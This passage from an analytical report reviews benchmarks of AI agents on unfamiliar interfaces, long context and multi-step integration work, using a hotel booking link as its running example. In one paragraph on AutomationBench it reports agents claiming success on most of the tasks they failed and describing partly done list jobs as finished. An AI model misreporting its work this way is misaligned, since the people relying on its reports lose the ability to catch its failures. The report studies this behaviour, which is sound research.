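Recall may still have played some part. The foundation believes that its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, had ended up in training data. Gemini 3 once used their standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the numbering was not in the prompt. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, but developers can still train models on large numbers of games in a similar style. Even without such training, any model will have encountered the basic ideas that each game combines, though in other forms. Success is therefore better evidence that a model can combine familiar ideas than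 that it can learn something wholly new.

### Why the two results differ

The 37% score on *AgentScript-Eval* and the 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 come from different models. Opus 4.8 did badly on both tests. *AgentScript-Eval* tested no models from the GPT-6 generation, so the whole gap between the two scores could be due to newer models. Given how much ARC-AGI-3 scores rose between Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra, it would be surprising if current models did not beat 37% on *AgentScript-Eval*.

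Feedback during the task might also matter. Every move in an ARC-AGI-3 game produces a new picture, whereas the models that scored 25% or less on AgentScript-Eval never saw their programs run. The results in the strange languages show how much difference feedback can make to a single model. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% on ARC-AGI-3 despite the feedback, at a slightly lower reasoning setting than the one that solved nearly every problem in the strange languages. On those problems, it had known goals, a specified language and Python to work in. Feedback seems to help an agent that can already tell what its goal is. Opus also had feedback in the AgentScript loop, including the graded checks, and still solved only a third of the tasks, although the 15-minute limit may have kept it from solving more.

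For private interfaces, the most important explanation is that discovering a rule is different from guessing a designer's purpose. In a game, every rule eventually affects what appears on the screen, and finishing a level confirms the goal. ARC Prize itself describes the games as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". A private interface may give no sign of its designer's purpose. Cloudbeds will accept a price of either £153.40 or £167.21, so an agent could send test bookings all day without learning which one the hotel meant.

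Neither benchmark tests that ability properly. The goals in ARC-AGI-3 are hidden, but agents can discover them by playing the games. AgentScript-Eval includes fields with misleading names, but agents could see from the checks when they had gone wrong, so they failed at least partly because they didn't correct their mistakes. Hallinan and colleagues came closer by disguising functions, though agents could usually learn what a function did by calling it.

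Models may still have trouble inferring what a user wants. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely difficult problems but struggles with this, though that is one reviewer's impression and other models may do better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed by GPT-6 Astra's notes on the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the robustness of that ability "THE key question" and expects the best results where a program can check the answer.

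Newer models are probably the biggest part of the explanation, followed by feedback. The effect of purpose is the least certain, because nobody has varied it while holding the model and the feedback fixed.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test whether agents learn an unfamiliar interface from a few examples by inventing a booking system after the models' training ended. They would run Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same harness and allow each agent zero, three, 15 or unlimited test bookings. Sharma and colleagues limited test runs in much the same way.

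Half of the system's rules would be visible, because breaking one would produce an error or change the total. The other half would concern purpose. For these, the system would accept any value, and a mistake would matter only later, for instance when the hotel charged the guest. So that agents could discover these rules, the researchers would put evidence in old invoices and let the agents question a simulated hotel manager. They would grade the agents on bookings they could not test, such as bookings for American travellers after earlier ones for Dutch travellers.

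The system should also come in two versions that look identical. A field called Rate would include tax in one version and exclude it in the other, and the examples would make the difference clear. An agent that relied on recall would tend to treat both versions alike, while one that learned from the examples would get both right. As a control, the researchers would remove the examples and other evidence to confirm that scores drop sharply. *CL-bench* (2026) ran this kind of control on tasks that depend on information in the prompt, and GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of them.

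| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Newer models | GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than Opus 4.8 even with no test bookings |
| Feedback | Both models improve sharply as test bookings increase |
| Purpose | GPT-6.2 Astra, with unlimited test bookings, gets the visible rules right and the others wrong |

More than one of these could be true, and the design would measure each effect. An easier first step would be to run GPT-6.2 Astra on the existing AgentScript tasks, in the same loop, with some of each task's checks hidden from it. If it passed the visible checks and failed the hidden ones, it would have fitted its program to the tests without working out what the program was for. The hotel would then still need someone to confirm what each field means before the agent sends real bookings.

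## Whether longer context windows let agents grasp whole systems

The meaning of each data field may already be written down in an old email or deep inside a manual. If so, an agent that could read everything at once would not have to guess. Integration work seems to need this ability because many mistakes come from facts that are documented in separate places. For example, Cloudbeds defines Rate on one page, Booking.com defines its book price on another, the traveller's country appears in a booking record, and the hotel's decision about children's ages may be in a three-year-old message.

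### How much text the hotel's link involves

The estimate below uses round numbers of 1,500 tokens per page of documentation, 10 per line of code and 300 per email.

| Material | Assumed amount | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' documentation | 250 pages | 375,000 |
| The adapter and its tests | 5,000 lines | 50,000 |
| Emails and tickets about past decisions | 250 messages | 75,000 |
| One month of logs | 1,000 bookings at 1,500 tokens each | 1,500,000 |

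Everything except the logs comes to 500,000 tokens, about half of Claude Fable 5.2's window. GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, including up to 922,000 of input, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. A month of logs would not fit in either window. The source code of the two companies' systems probably would not fit either, and the agent would not be allowed to see it.

Cost is a minor obstacle. OpenAI doubles its input prices for requests above 272,000 tokens, but an agent that sent the 500,000 tokens with each of 100 calls would still spend only about $50 on input if OpenAI's servers cached the repeated text. Whether the model makes good use of all that text matters more for the hotel.

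### One window, many effective contexts

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) ties effective context to a chosen standard of reliability on a given kind of work, so a model's effective context differs from job to job. A model may find a single fact among 128,000 tokens but handle far fewer when a code change depends on how several files relate.

The advertised size of a model's context window is a poor guide to whether an agent can grasp a whole system. In March 2026, three models with windows of about a million tokens were given the same test near the full length of those windows. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). No single percentage could describe how much of the window all three models use reliably, or even how much one of them uses on two different jobs, though CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, gives 50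 to 65% as a rule of thumb.

### From one hidden sentence to a chain of references

The simplest long-context test hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. Models had nearly solved this test by the first half of 2026, when CodingFleet listed GPT-5.5 at 96% and Gemini 3 at 99% with a million tokens. For the hotel, the equivalent task is finding Cloudbeds' definition of Rate by looking for the word "Rate", which an ordinary text search can also do.

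In NoLiMa, a harder test, the question shares no wording with the fact needed to answer it. For example, an agent looking for a commission might have to recognize it in an email that mentions the agency "keeps 15% of what the guest pays". *General Decision Models* (October 2026) tested two recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on two other long-context benchmarks and a multiple-choice version of NoLiMa. Accuracy declined with length, even though the NoLiMa texts were only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long. The best closed models may do much better, but neither OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a score for NoLiMa or for LongBench v2, another demanding test.

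MRCR tests whether a model can distinguish similar items. In the test, as described in LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model reads a long invented conversation in which the same request occurs several times, and must return the response to one particular occurrence. The hardest common version repeats the request eight times. An agent faces a similar problem when it needs the fifth version of a booking that a guest has changed seven times.

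GraphWalks requires following chains of references. The prompt describes a network of points and links, and the model must search it breadth-first, starting at one point and working outwards link by link. This is the same kind of work as tracing a wrong price from an invoice to a booking, then to a rate plan and a tax rule.

The table shows how scores on the two tests fall as the input gets longer. OpenAI published the MRCR figures in September 2026. The GraphWalks figures are from Anthropic's June system card, as quoted by Agentpedia. All four models have since been replaced.

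| Model | Test | Score at shorter length | Score at longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, eight items | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, eight items | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks search | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks search | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |

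Scores on both tests rose very quickly. OpenAI's best MRCR score near a million tokens rose from 36.6% in March to 96.3% in September. On GraphWalks between 256,000 and a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7%, and Anthropic reported 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists Opus 4.6 at 61.5%, apparently on a different mix of lengths, so comparisons between sources need care. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suggested that with GPT-6 Astra OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the field's continuing problems.

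That is a reasonable reading of the MRCR result, but MRCR only tests whether a model can find the right passage and reproduce it, not whether it can tell that two passages conflict. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder in other ways. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all now old models, did well on several of the basic versions, but their performance collapsed as the difficulty rose, even though the tasks got no longer.

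Longer contexts seem to reduce accuracy most on questions that require combining many documents. One example is "Which of our rate plans exclude city tax?", where missing a single plan makes the answer wrong. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) tested 11 models at three context lengths. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, and it fell fastest on questions that spanned documents. GLM 4.6 did worse at 200,000 tokens than the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B did at 32,000.

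*StateBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in November 2026, measures how well models track information that changes partway through a text, at four levels of difficulty. Documentation and old emails often contain both a rule and its replacement, so an agent that finds the right topic could still apply the old rule.

### Why accuracy falls

A model decides how much each earlier token matters by giving it a weight, and in standard attention the weights add up to one. Suppose one token is relevant and $n$ others are not, and the relevant one has a matching score higher by $g$. Its share of the weight is:

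$$w = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-g}}$$

With $g = 10$, the relevant token gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 others and about 4% among 500,000. Getting back to 96% would take a gap of about 16. Near-duplicates make this harder because they match the question almost as well as the right passage, which is probably part of why eight similar items are harder to handle than one. The formula greatly simplifies real models, which combine many attention heads over many layers, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that training can overcome much of the problem.

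Researchers also reported in 2023 that models used the beginning and end of a prompt better than the middle, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". Those models are now obsolete, but *General Decision Models* found the same U-shaped pattern in October 2026 in all three models it tested at up to 16,000 tokens.

Longer inputs can hurt performance even when the model has found the right passage. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a longer input alone can weaken reasoning, as well as other work that links the failures more to the complexity of the reasoning than to length. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 older models became less reliable as inputs grew longer, even on simple tasks, including one with repeated words.

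Agents add to the problem. A search agent's window gradually fills with redundant or only loosely relevant results, as Chroma points out elsewhere. The hotel's agent might start with 20,000 well-chosen tokens and end an afternoon of debugging with 400,000 tokens of failed attempts and log files.

### Giving the agent less to read

Retrieval keeps the prompt short by searching for relevant passages and loading only those, but the agent can miss information it doesn't search for. An agent copying a price will probably search for "price" and may not search for how tax display depends on the traveller's country. If the whole manual were in the context window, the model might notice that dependency.

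Another method is compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work when the window fills up and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why a fix failed. Its coding tool Codex therefore lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes across windows and search the full text of earlier ones. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and did not report how much it helped.

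GPT-6 Astra has results on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, which can be compared with the model held fixed. The adapted harness, with preserved reasoning and compaction, scored far higher than the notes-only one and cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000, according to ARC Prize. Notes alone evidently lost something important. But the adapted harness made two changes at once, so we can't tell how much compaction contributed.

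Developers can also split the work among several agents, each with its own window. Anthropic tested this with Claude Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, a set of program-rebuilding tasks. A team of five equal agents reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a single agent needed. A lead agent that could create helpers as it chose achieved the best final score. Both arrangements used more tokens than a single agent to reach a given score. Anthropic's earlier research system reportedly beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90%, but the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the benefit of splitting work may therefore come from using more tokens.

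Splitting a task among agents is particularly risky for integrations. In Anthropic's setup, a helper sees only the lead agent's instructions, not the original task. If the lead doesn't mention that a tentative booking leaves rooms on sale, the helper handling availability has to find that out itself.

The most direct comparison with supplying everything is in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, July 2026). Sam-Bodden gave agents real software problems from SWE-bench Verified and told them where to make each change, so conditions differed only in how the prompt represented the code. Compressed versions of the files worked as well as the complete files and used 19,000 context tokens per solved problem instead of 94,000.

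The type of compression mattered a lot. Summaries did poorly, and those from a frontier model did no better than those from a three-billion-parameter model. An agent editing code probably needs the exact text of the lines it will change, which a summary leaves out. In 70 problems that involved several files, replacing the rest of each file with an outline helped no more than deleting it, though 70 problems are too few to rule out a small benefit.

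For the hotel, this suggests giving an agent the exact definitions of Rate and the book price rather than a summary of both manuals. But Sam-Bodden's agents did not have to find the relevant code. The hotel's agent would have to discover that it needed those two definitions, and reading widely might help it do so.

### What whole repositories reveal

A code repository holds all the files of a software project, so it is a natural test of whether an agent can grasp a whole system. The most impressive evidence comes from ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a program it can run but whose code it can't read, along with the documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 passed an average of 87.6% of the hidden tests on the 166 tasks that Anthropic considered reliable.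 Some of its runs filled the entire million-token window.

That is strong evidence that agents can keep a large project coherent, but weaker evidence about the hotel. The agent could run the original program whenever it was unsure, while the hotel's agent has no working link to consult. Also, 87.6% is the average share of tests passed, not the share of programs rebuilt correctly, and a database that passes nine tests in ten could still lose bookings.

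Window size hardly explains the result either. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.3%, so the newest of the three models improved on them by only a point or two. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites software migrations that would have been infeasible without the new models as evidence of better models, not longer windows.

Earlier models' results on long inputs are less encouraging. *LOCA-bench* (February 2026) kept the kind of task the same while lengthening the description of the agent's environment. Most models exceeded 70% accuracy at 8,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 96%, but average accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew. On *CL-bench*, which requires learning new rules from supplied material, the best model at 32,000 tokens and above, GPT-5.1, solved just 16.2% of tasks. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) uses realistic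 jobs that take an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. Closed models scored 48.4% and open ones 32.1%. Newer models would probably do much better on all three benchmarks, as they have on MRCR.

Adding material to a model's context can reduce its accuracy even when the context window has room for it. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) cites an experiment on translating code between programming languages, in which accuracy peaked with a few examples and then declined as the researchers added more, even though the models' windows could hold them all.

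Many projects now also supply context through a guidance file, often called AGENTS.md, that explains their conventions to coding agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared three ways of supplying such files in 288 agent runs. Any effect on correctness was at most 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex, and may have been zero. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found no correlation between a file's length and the agents' success, though the files raised costs because agents tended to follow them. Agents can work out a lot about a public project from its code and documentation, so a file may add little. But they can't learn the hotel's private rules by reading code, so a short file explaining those rules could help far more than these studies suggest. In AgentScript-Eval, rewording one guide changed the results considerably, which also suggests that how a file is written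 matters more than its length.

Elaborate search tools don't reliably solve the problem of choosing what to read. *ContextBench* (2026) ran five coding agents on the same model, GPT-5, and measured how well each found the code needed to fix a problem. The more elaborate agents often did worse than mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that served as the baseline.

### Does a longer window predict success?

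*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) comes closest to claiming that longer context windows let agents grasp whole systems. Its agents had to build entire repositories from written descriptions, and Claude models with million-token windows did much better than models with smaller ones. GPT-5 did worse than its window size would suggest, so *NL2Repo-Bench* calls window size "necessary but not sufficient". But the models also differed in training, skill and tendency to keep working, and any of these could explain Claude's better results, so the data can't establish that a large window is necessary.

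To separate the effect of window size from that of the model, researchers would have to run the same model with several window sizes on the same tasks. *Rivet* (October 2026) did this for four models in the same harness, with 4,000 and 8,000 tokens of context, on two benchmarks of coding in existing repositories. But it was designed to compare ways of choosing which code to include, and even 8,000 tokens is less than 1% of a million-token window. Running one model at 100,000 and at 900,000 tokens would test the forecast better, and would be easy because a harness can start compaction at either length.

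Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on MRCR, a long-context test, at a million tokens. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2%, which CodingFleet attributes to a deliberate trade-off for honesty. Yet Epoch AI rates the two almost equally on its general capabilities index, at 155.55 and 156.31. A model can evidently get much worse at a long-context test without becoming less capable overall. This is only weak evidence about agents on long jobs, because most of the benchmarks in the index probably fit in a short window.

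The forecast that longer windows will let agents understand whole systems assumes that gains on other tasks will carry over, and there is little direct evidence that they will. Context length did limit the models of early 2026. That limit has nearly disappeared for finding and copying passages, and agents now rebuild large programs. But on current evidence, better models explain these gains at least as plausibly as longer windows do, and a window of any size helps only with facts that somebody has written down.

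A hotel could run a similar comparison with its own material. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving an agent the same tasks with controlled additions to the context and repeating each run, because a single run can't separate the effect of length from chance. The hotel might test 20 booking problems, each with 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 tokens of documentation, always including the pages that contain the answer. If the agent recorded £167.21 reliably at 100,000 tokens but not at 500,000, the hotel would do better to have it search the manuals than read them whole.

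## Whether tool use adds up to working integrations

Once the hotel's agent has found the right definitions, it must send valid calls, complete jobs that take many calls, and build an adapter that keeps converting bookings correctly as both companies change their software. Agents now make single calls very well, but their scores fall as jobs get longer and harder. There is little evidence on whether the adapters they build keep working for months.

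### From one call to a finished job

A call is valid if it names a real operation and gives arguments of the right type. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a 2025 paper, tested this skill by parsing each call and checking its structure, a method that scales to thousands of functions. The best models excelled at single calls, while memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results remained open problems. But a valid call can still be wrong. For example, a call that puts £153.40 in the hotel's Rate field is valid even if that amount is not the correct rate.

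Newer tests grade agents on the outcome. Since June 2024, the τ-bench family has tested whether an agent can help a simulated customer from start to finish. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added tasks that depend on large collections of internal company documents. In the banking version, an agent must find the relevant rules among roughly 700 linked documents and then update accounts correctly. In March 2026, the best models completed about a quarter of these tasks. Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a percentage point behind.

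The broadest recent test is *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, November 2026), which simulated 35 real services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, with 809 operations written from the services' documentation. It ran 12 models in each of five harnesses on 396 tasks, three times per task. A typical reference solution takes 17 calls across at least two services. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 70.0%, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 52.4%. The task writers kept only tasks that a strong model had failed without help, so agents would probably do better on ordinary office work.

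An agent's success rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), also from November, GPT-6 Astra solved 138 of 148 routine tasks but only 28 of 43 that called for a strategy. All 27 models tested did worse on the strategy tasks. The hotel's link involves both routine work, such as copying a guest's name, and strategy, such as choosing among three prices.

Agents can usually make the calls an integration needs, but they struggle to find the right operation, record or rule. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tested this at Zapier, a company that connects business applications. Agents received a business request, searched for suitable operations among about 500 in 47 simulated applications, and had to follow written company policies. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. Given hints about which operations to call,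 with clues about the arguments but not their values, even small models such as Claude Haiku scored around 80 to 100%. Haiku also scored 97% on a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions. The models are now old and the tasks were deliberately hard, so we can infer little about current agents from the 9.9% score.

Agents also tended to report success when they had failed. Opus did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. When a task involved a list, such as 12 emails, agents often handled only some of the items and then summarised the job as if they had done them all. A hotel that relied on its agent's reports would miss most of these failures.

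Some information isn't in any system, so the agent has to ask for it. Yang and colleagues wrote 100 tasks that depended on something only the user knew. The agent never consulted the user in 29.5% of attempts, and only 4.7% of those succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied. Newer models may be getting better at this. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%. The harness can also matter. In one harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 calls searching for a fact that only the user knew, while in a simpler one it asked the user. For the hotel, the age at which the agency counts a child as an adult is this kind of fact.

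### Three attempts at the same task

A success rate of 70% can sound nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on what the hotel needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then over $k$ attempts:

$$P(\text{at least one succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.7$, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time, but all three succeed only 34% of the time. The 97% figure applies when a good test can pick out the working adapter from three candidates, but an agent that does the same job every week with nobody checking the results is better described by the 34% figure.

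Both figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, because some tasks are much harder for a given agent than others. In the extreme case, an agent would always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail on the rest, so its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and its chance of succeeding all three times would both be 70%.

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for checking where real agents fall. Its 323 tasks use simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner from the Chinese company Tencent, which agents reach through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP). Other test suites connect agents to live MCP servers, which are more realistic but hard to reset between runs. In *E-Bench*, an attempt succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the correct one, which takes about 25 correct changes on average.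 Each model tried every task three times.

| Model (July 2026) | Average attempt | At least one of three: if independent | Observed | All three: if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 98.2% | 87.6% | 40.2% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, able to run code | 81.1% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 53.4% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 71.9% | 53.6% | 4.1% | 17.3% |

Real agents repeat the same outcome on a task more often than they would if each attempt were independent, so they gain less from retrying. Kimi K3 solved 59% of the tasks every time, failed 12% every time and had mixed results on the other 29%. Yang and colleagues' results look similar. Across all their models and harnesses, the average success rate was 49.2%, and two runs of the same agent on the same task had different outcomes 21.7% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that average chance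 of success, the two runs would have differed about half the time. Part of this consistency comes from averaging strong and weak models together, but the Kimi K3 results show that a single model can be consistent too.

Correlated failures make repetition a less reliable check. An agent that misreads Rate once will probably misread it again, and three adapters that match because they share the same error would look like confirmation.

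### A hundred steps in a row

Small error rates compound over long jobs. A job of 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, finishes correctly only 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.9% success per step. GPT-6 Astra scored 70% on tasks with a typical length of 17 calls, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to about 97.9% success per call. This conversion is rough, because not every call matters and the agents often failed by overlooking something rather than by getting a call wrong.

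The simple calculation is too pessimistic if agents notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of finishing $n$ steps becomes:

$$P(\text{finish}) = \bigl(p + (1-p)\,r\bigr)^n$$

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing 100 steps at 99% each |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 28% | 49% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine errors in ten is therefore as good as one that makes a tenth as many errors. But an agent can repair only the errors it notices. The 28% in the table comes from tests by Li and colleagues on live commercial services, where only 17 of the 61 calls that broke a rule stated in prose produced an error message. An agent that repaired every error that produced a message and none of the others would finish about half of its hundred-step jobs. A better model might repair more than 28% by checking results against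 the documentation to find errors that produce no message.

Retries may also help least for the models that fail most often. In *Herding CATs* (2026), which focused on small models, models with higher first-attempt success tended to gain more from retries, with a correlation of about 0.5. The paper interprets this to mean that retries help only when a model can learn from the error message.

A second way to finish long jobs is to take fewer steps. Zheng and colleagues reran their tasks with agents that could write short programs instead of making every call separately. Calls per task fell from about 60 to 16 on average, and all 11 models did better. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, and its rate of succeeding in all three attempts rose from 50.8% to 68.7%. The gains were largest on tasks that required filtering and complete retrieval of data, where a program can go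 through every item in a list. They were smallest on tasks that depended on an exact threshold or limit, where the agent still has to decide which rule applies.

When the model writes an adapter, it writes the code once, and that code then handles every booking. The hundred-step calculation no longer describes the risk, because the same code gives the same answer to the same kind of booking. A 1% error rate would therefore usually mean that the adapter always gets one kind of booking wrong.

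Suppose the adapter fails only for American travellers, who make 1% of the hotel's bookings. A test on 100 randomly chosen past bookings has a 37% chance of including none of theirs and so missing the fault. With 300 bookings, the chance is still about 5%. A tester who picked one booking from each country would find the fault, but would first have to realise that the traveller's country might matter.

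### Field boundaries from tractors

Researchers were trying to make programs combine services automatically long before language models. This work, called automated service composition, mostly relied on formal descriptions of what each service does. Few companies adopted the approach because writing those descriptions was hard work. A similar effort to attach machine-readable meanings to web data has existed for decades but has been only partly adopted.

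Language models replace the formal description with ordinary documentation and a request in plain language. Early results were mixed. *Prompt2DAG* (2025) had 13 models generate data-processing pipelines for five business cases. A single prompt produced a working pipeline in 29.2% of attempts, and splitting the job into stages raised that to 66.2%. *CrossPL* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,982 tasks in writing code that connects programs in different languages, and even the best struggled. The study graded the code by looking for the expected sequence of steps and did not run it, so a program could pass and still send the wrong data.

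The experiment closest to the hotel's problem did check the data. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLM-based interoperability*, Falcão, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could make two systems exchange data without an engineer. They collected the boundaries of 222 real farm fields and stored them in a format based on that of the tractor maker John Deere. A model had to convert each record to GeoJSON, a public format for shapes on maps.

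The task is harder than it looks because the first format labels each point's latitude and longitude, while GeoJSON gives two unlabeled numbers with longitude first. A converter that kept the original order would produce a valid file but move the paper's example field from northern Germany to the sea off Somalia.

Falcão and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to convert data. In direct conversion, the model reads a record and writes the converted version. In the other method, the model writes a Python program that does the conversion. The prompt included one sample of the target format but no worked conversion. The researchers ran 12 open models three times on each of four versions of the data, after dropping a thirteenth that was too large and had been selected by mistake. They left one model out of the direct test because it was extremely slow and had failed every attempt up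 to that point.

| Version | What the output had to contain | Best score, direct | Best score, written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The boundary only | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| 2 | The boundary and an identifier | 0.995 | 0.93 |
| 3 | Also the area in hectares | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 4 | The area in acres instead, from a source in hectares | 0 | 0.75 |

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had the best scores for direct conversion on the first three versions. When the models wrote code to do the conversion, it led on versions 3 and 4, while Llama 3 70B was slightly ahead on versions 1 and 2. Most of the other models did much worse, and most scored below 0.2 for direct conversion on the first three versions. The researchers had chosen models that scored above 0.7 on a standard coding benchmark, so these results suggest that coding scores don't reliably predict skill at integration, though the models were small and are now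 long out of date.

When one unit changed and the area had to be in acres, no model converted any record correctly by the direct method. Llama 3 70B wrote working code for about 90% of the records in each of the other versions, but its score fell to 0.01 in this one.

The zero for direct conversion probably exaggerates the problem. The grading apparently required a match on every digit of the expected areas, which run to 17 digits. That is close to impossible for a model that writes the answer without a calculator, and three digits would be enough for a farmer. Some of the expected answers may also have been wrong. The example printed in the paper gives a field of 0.0922 hectares as 0.2479 acres, when the right figure is about 0.2277. But written code matched the expected answers three times in four, so most of them must have been right.

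Direct conversion can also introduce errors even when its scores are high. On version 2, the best model got 221 of the 222 records right in every run. At that rate, a hotel with 1,000 bookings a month would store four or five wrong ones each month, with no pattern to help anyone find them. Falcão and colleagues therefore prefer written code, which behaves the same way every time and costs almost nothing to reuse.

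However, they did not test whether a program could be reused on other records. They report nearly 64,000 model calls, which works out at one call per record for each method, so a model wrote a new program for every record. A score of 0.93 means that 93% of those programs converted the record they were written for. It doesn't measure how many of the other 221 records each program would have converted, which is what a hotel would want to know.

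### Ten kinds of mismatch

In *SAGAI-MID*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) built a working system around the same two methods. The system intercepts messages between two services. For each message, it looks up and compares the sender's and receiver's schemas, then has a model either convert the data or write an adapter. It checks the result against the receiver's schema. If the check fails, the system asks the model for three new mappings and takes a majority vote. If that also fails, it uses fixed rules.

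The test covered six models, all old by now, on ten small scenarios, with three runs of each combination and prices as of February 2026. Written code averaged 0.83 and direct conversion 0.77. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning scored highest, at 0.90, and was also the cheapest, at $0.18 for all its runs. GPT-5 scored 0.80 and cost $6.25.

The averages conceal big differences between scenarios. The table below shows seven of the ten, averaged over the six models.

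| Scenario | Direct | Written code |
|---|---|---|
| Change the style of field names | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flatten nested data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Convert dates to a different standard | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Move from version 1 of a weather service to version 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| All types of mismatch together | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Convert sensor readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Rename measurements to fit an industry convention | 0.50 | 0.56 |

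Every model scored at least 0.98 for producing the right fields, and Larsen and Moghaddam reasonably conclude that the difficulty lies in the values. But a high field score is easy to get, because it measures only whether the output contains the expected field names, and the models were given the target schema. The hotel's faulty adapter, with £153.40 under Rate, would get a perfect field score.

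The low scores on the Celsius scenario are strange, because the formula is one line long. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, got it right every time with direct conversion, while GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Grok scored zero. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that reasoning models overthink simple tasks. It seems at least as likely that the scenario was ambiguous and the reasoning models consistently chose an interpretation that the handwritten answer key did not allow. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that the key may contain human errors.

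This is a clear case of correlated failure. If Grok scored zero on one scenario and 0.90 overall, it must have solved the other nine essentially every time. Rerunning the failed scenario would not have helped. Neither would the majority vote, because the system holds a vote only when the output breaks the schema, and a wrong temperature is still a number, which the schema accepts.

The last safeguard, a set of fixed rules that always produces some output, could do harm in a hotel. The authors defend it on the grounds that a failed conversion is worse than an imperfect one. That may be true for a weather display, but for room prices a halted feed is safer than a plausible wrong price.

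Larsen and Moghaddam point out that ten scenarios are too few to establish much about any one kind of mismatch. Repeating the test with GPT-6.2 Astra would probably cost very little, and a current model is unlikely to still fail to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

### What the experimenters supplied

The two experiments show that models available in 2025 could often write a small adapter between two formats they had been given. Marro and Torr's forecast that agents will connect any two services on demand is much broader. In both experiments, people had done much of an integrator's job before the model started.

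The researchers had chosen the two systems and decided what data should flow between them. Larsen and Moghaddam registered the schemas for each route in advance, and messages on any other route pass through their system unchanged. Falcão and colleagues provided a sample of the output they wanted. The researchers also had the correct answers to score the results against, which a hotel connecting to a new agency does not have.

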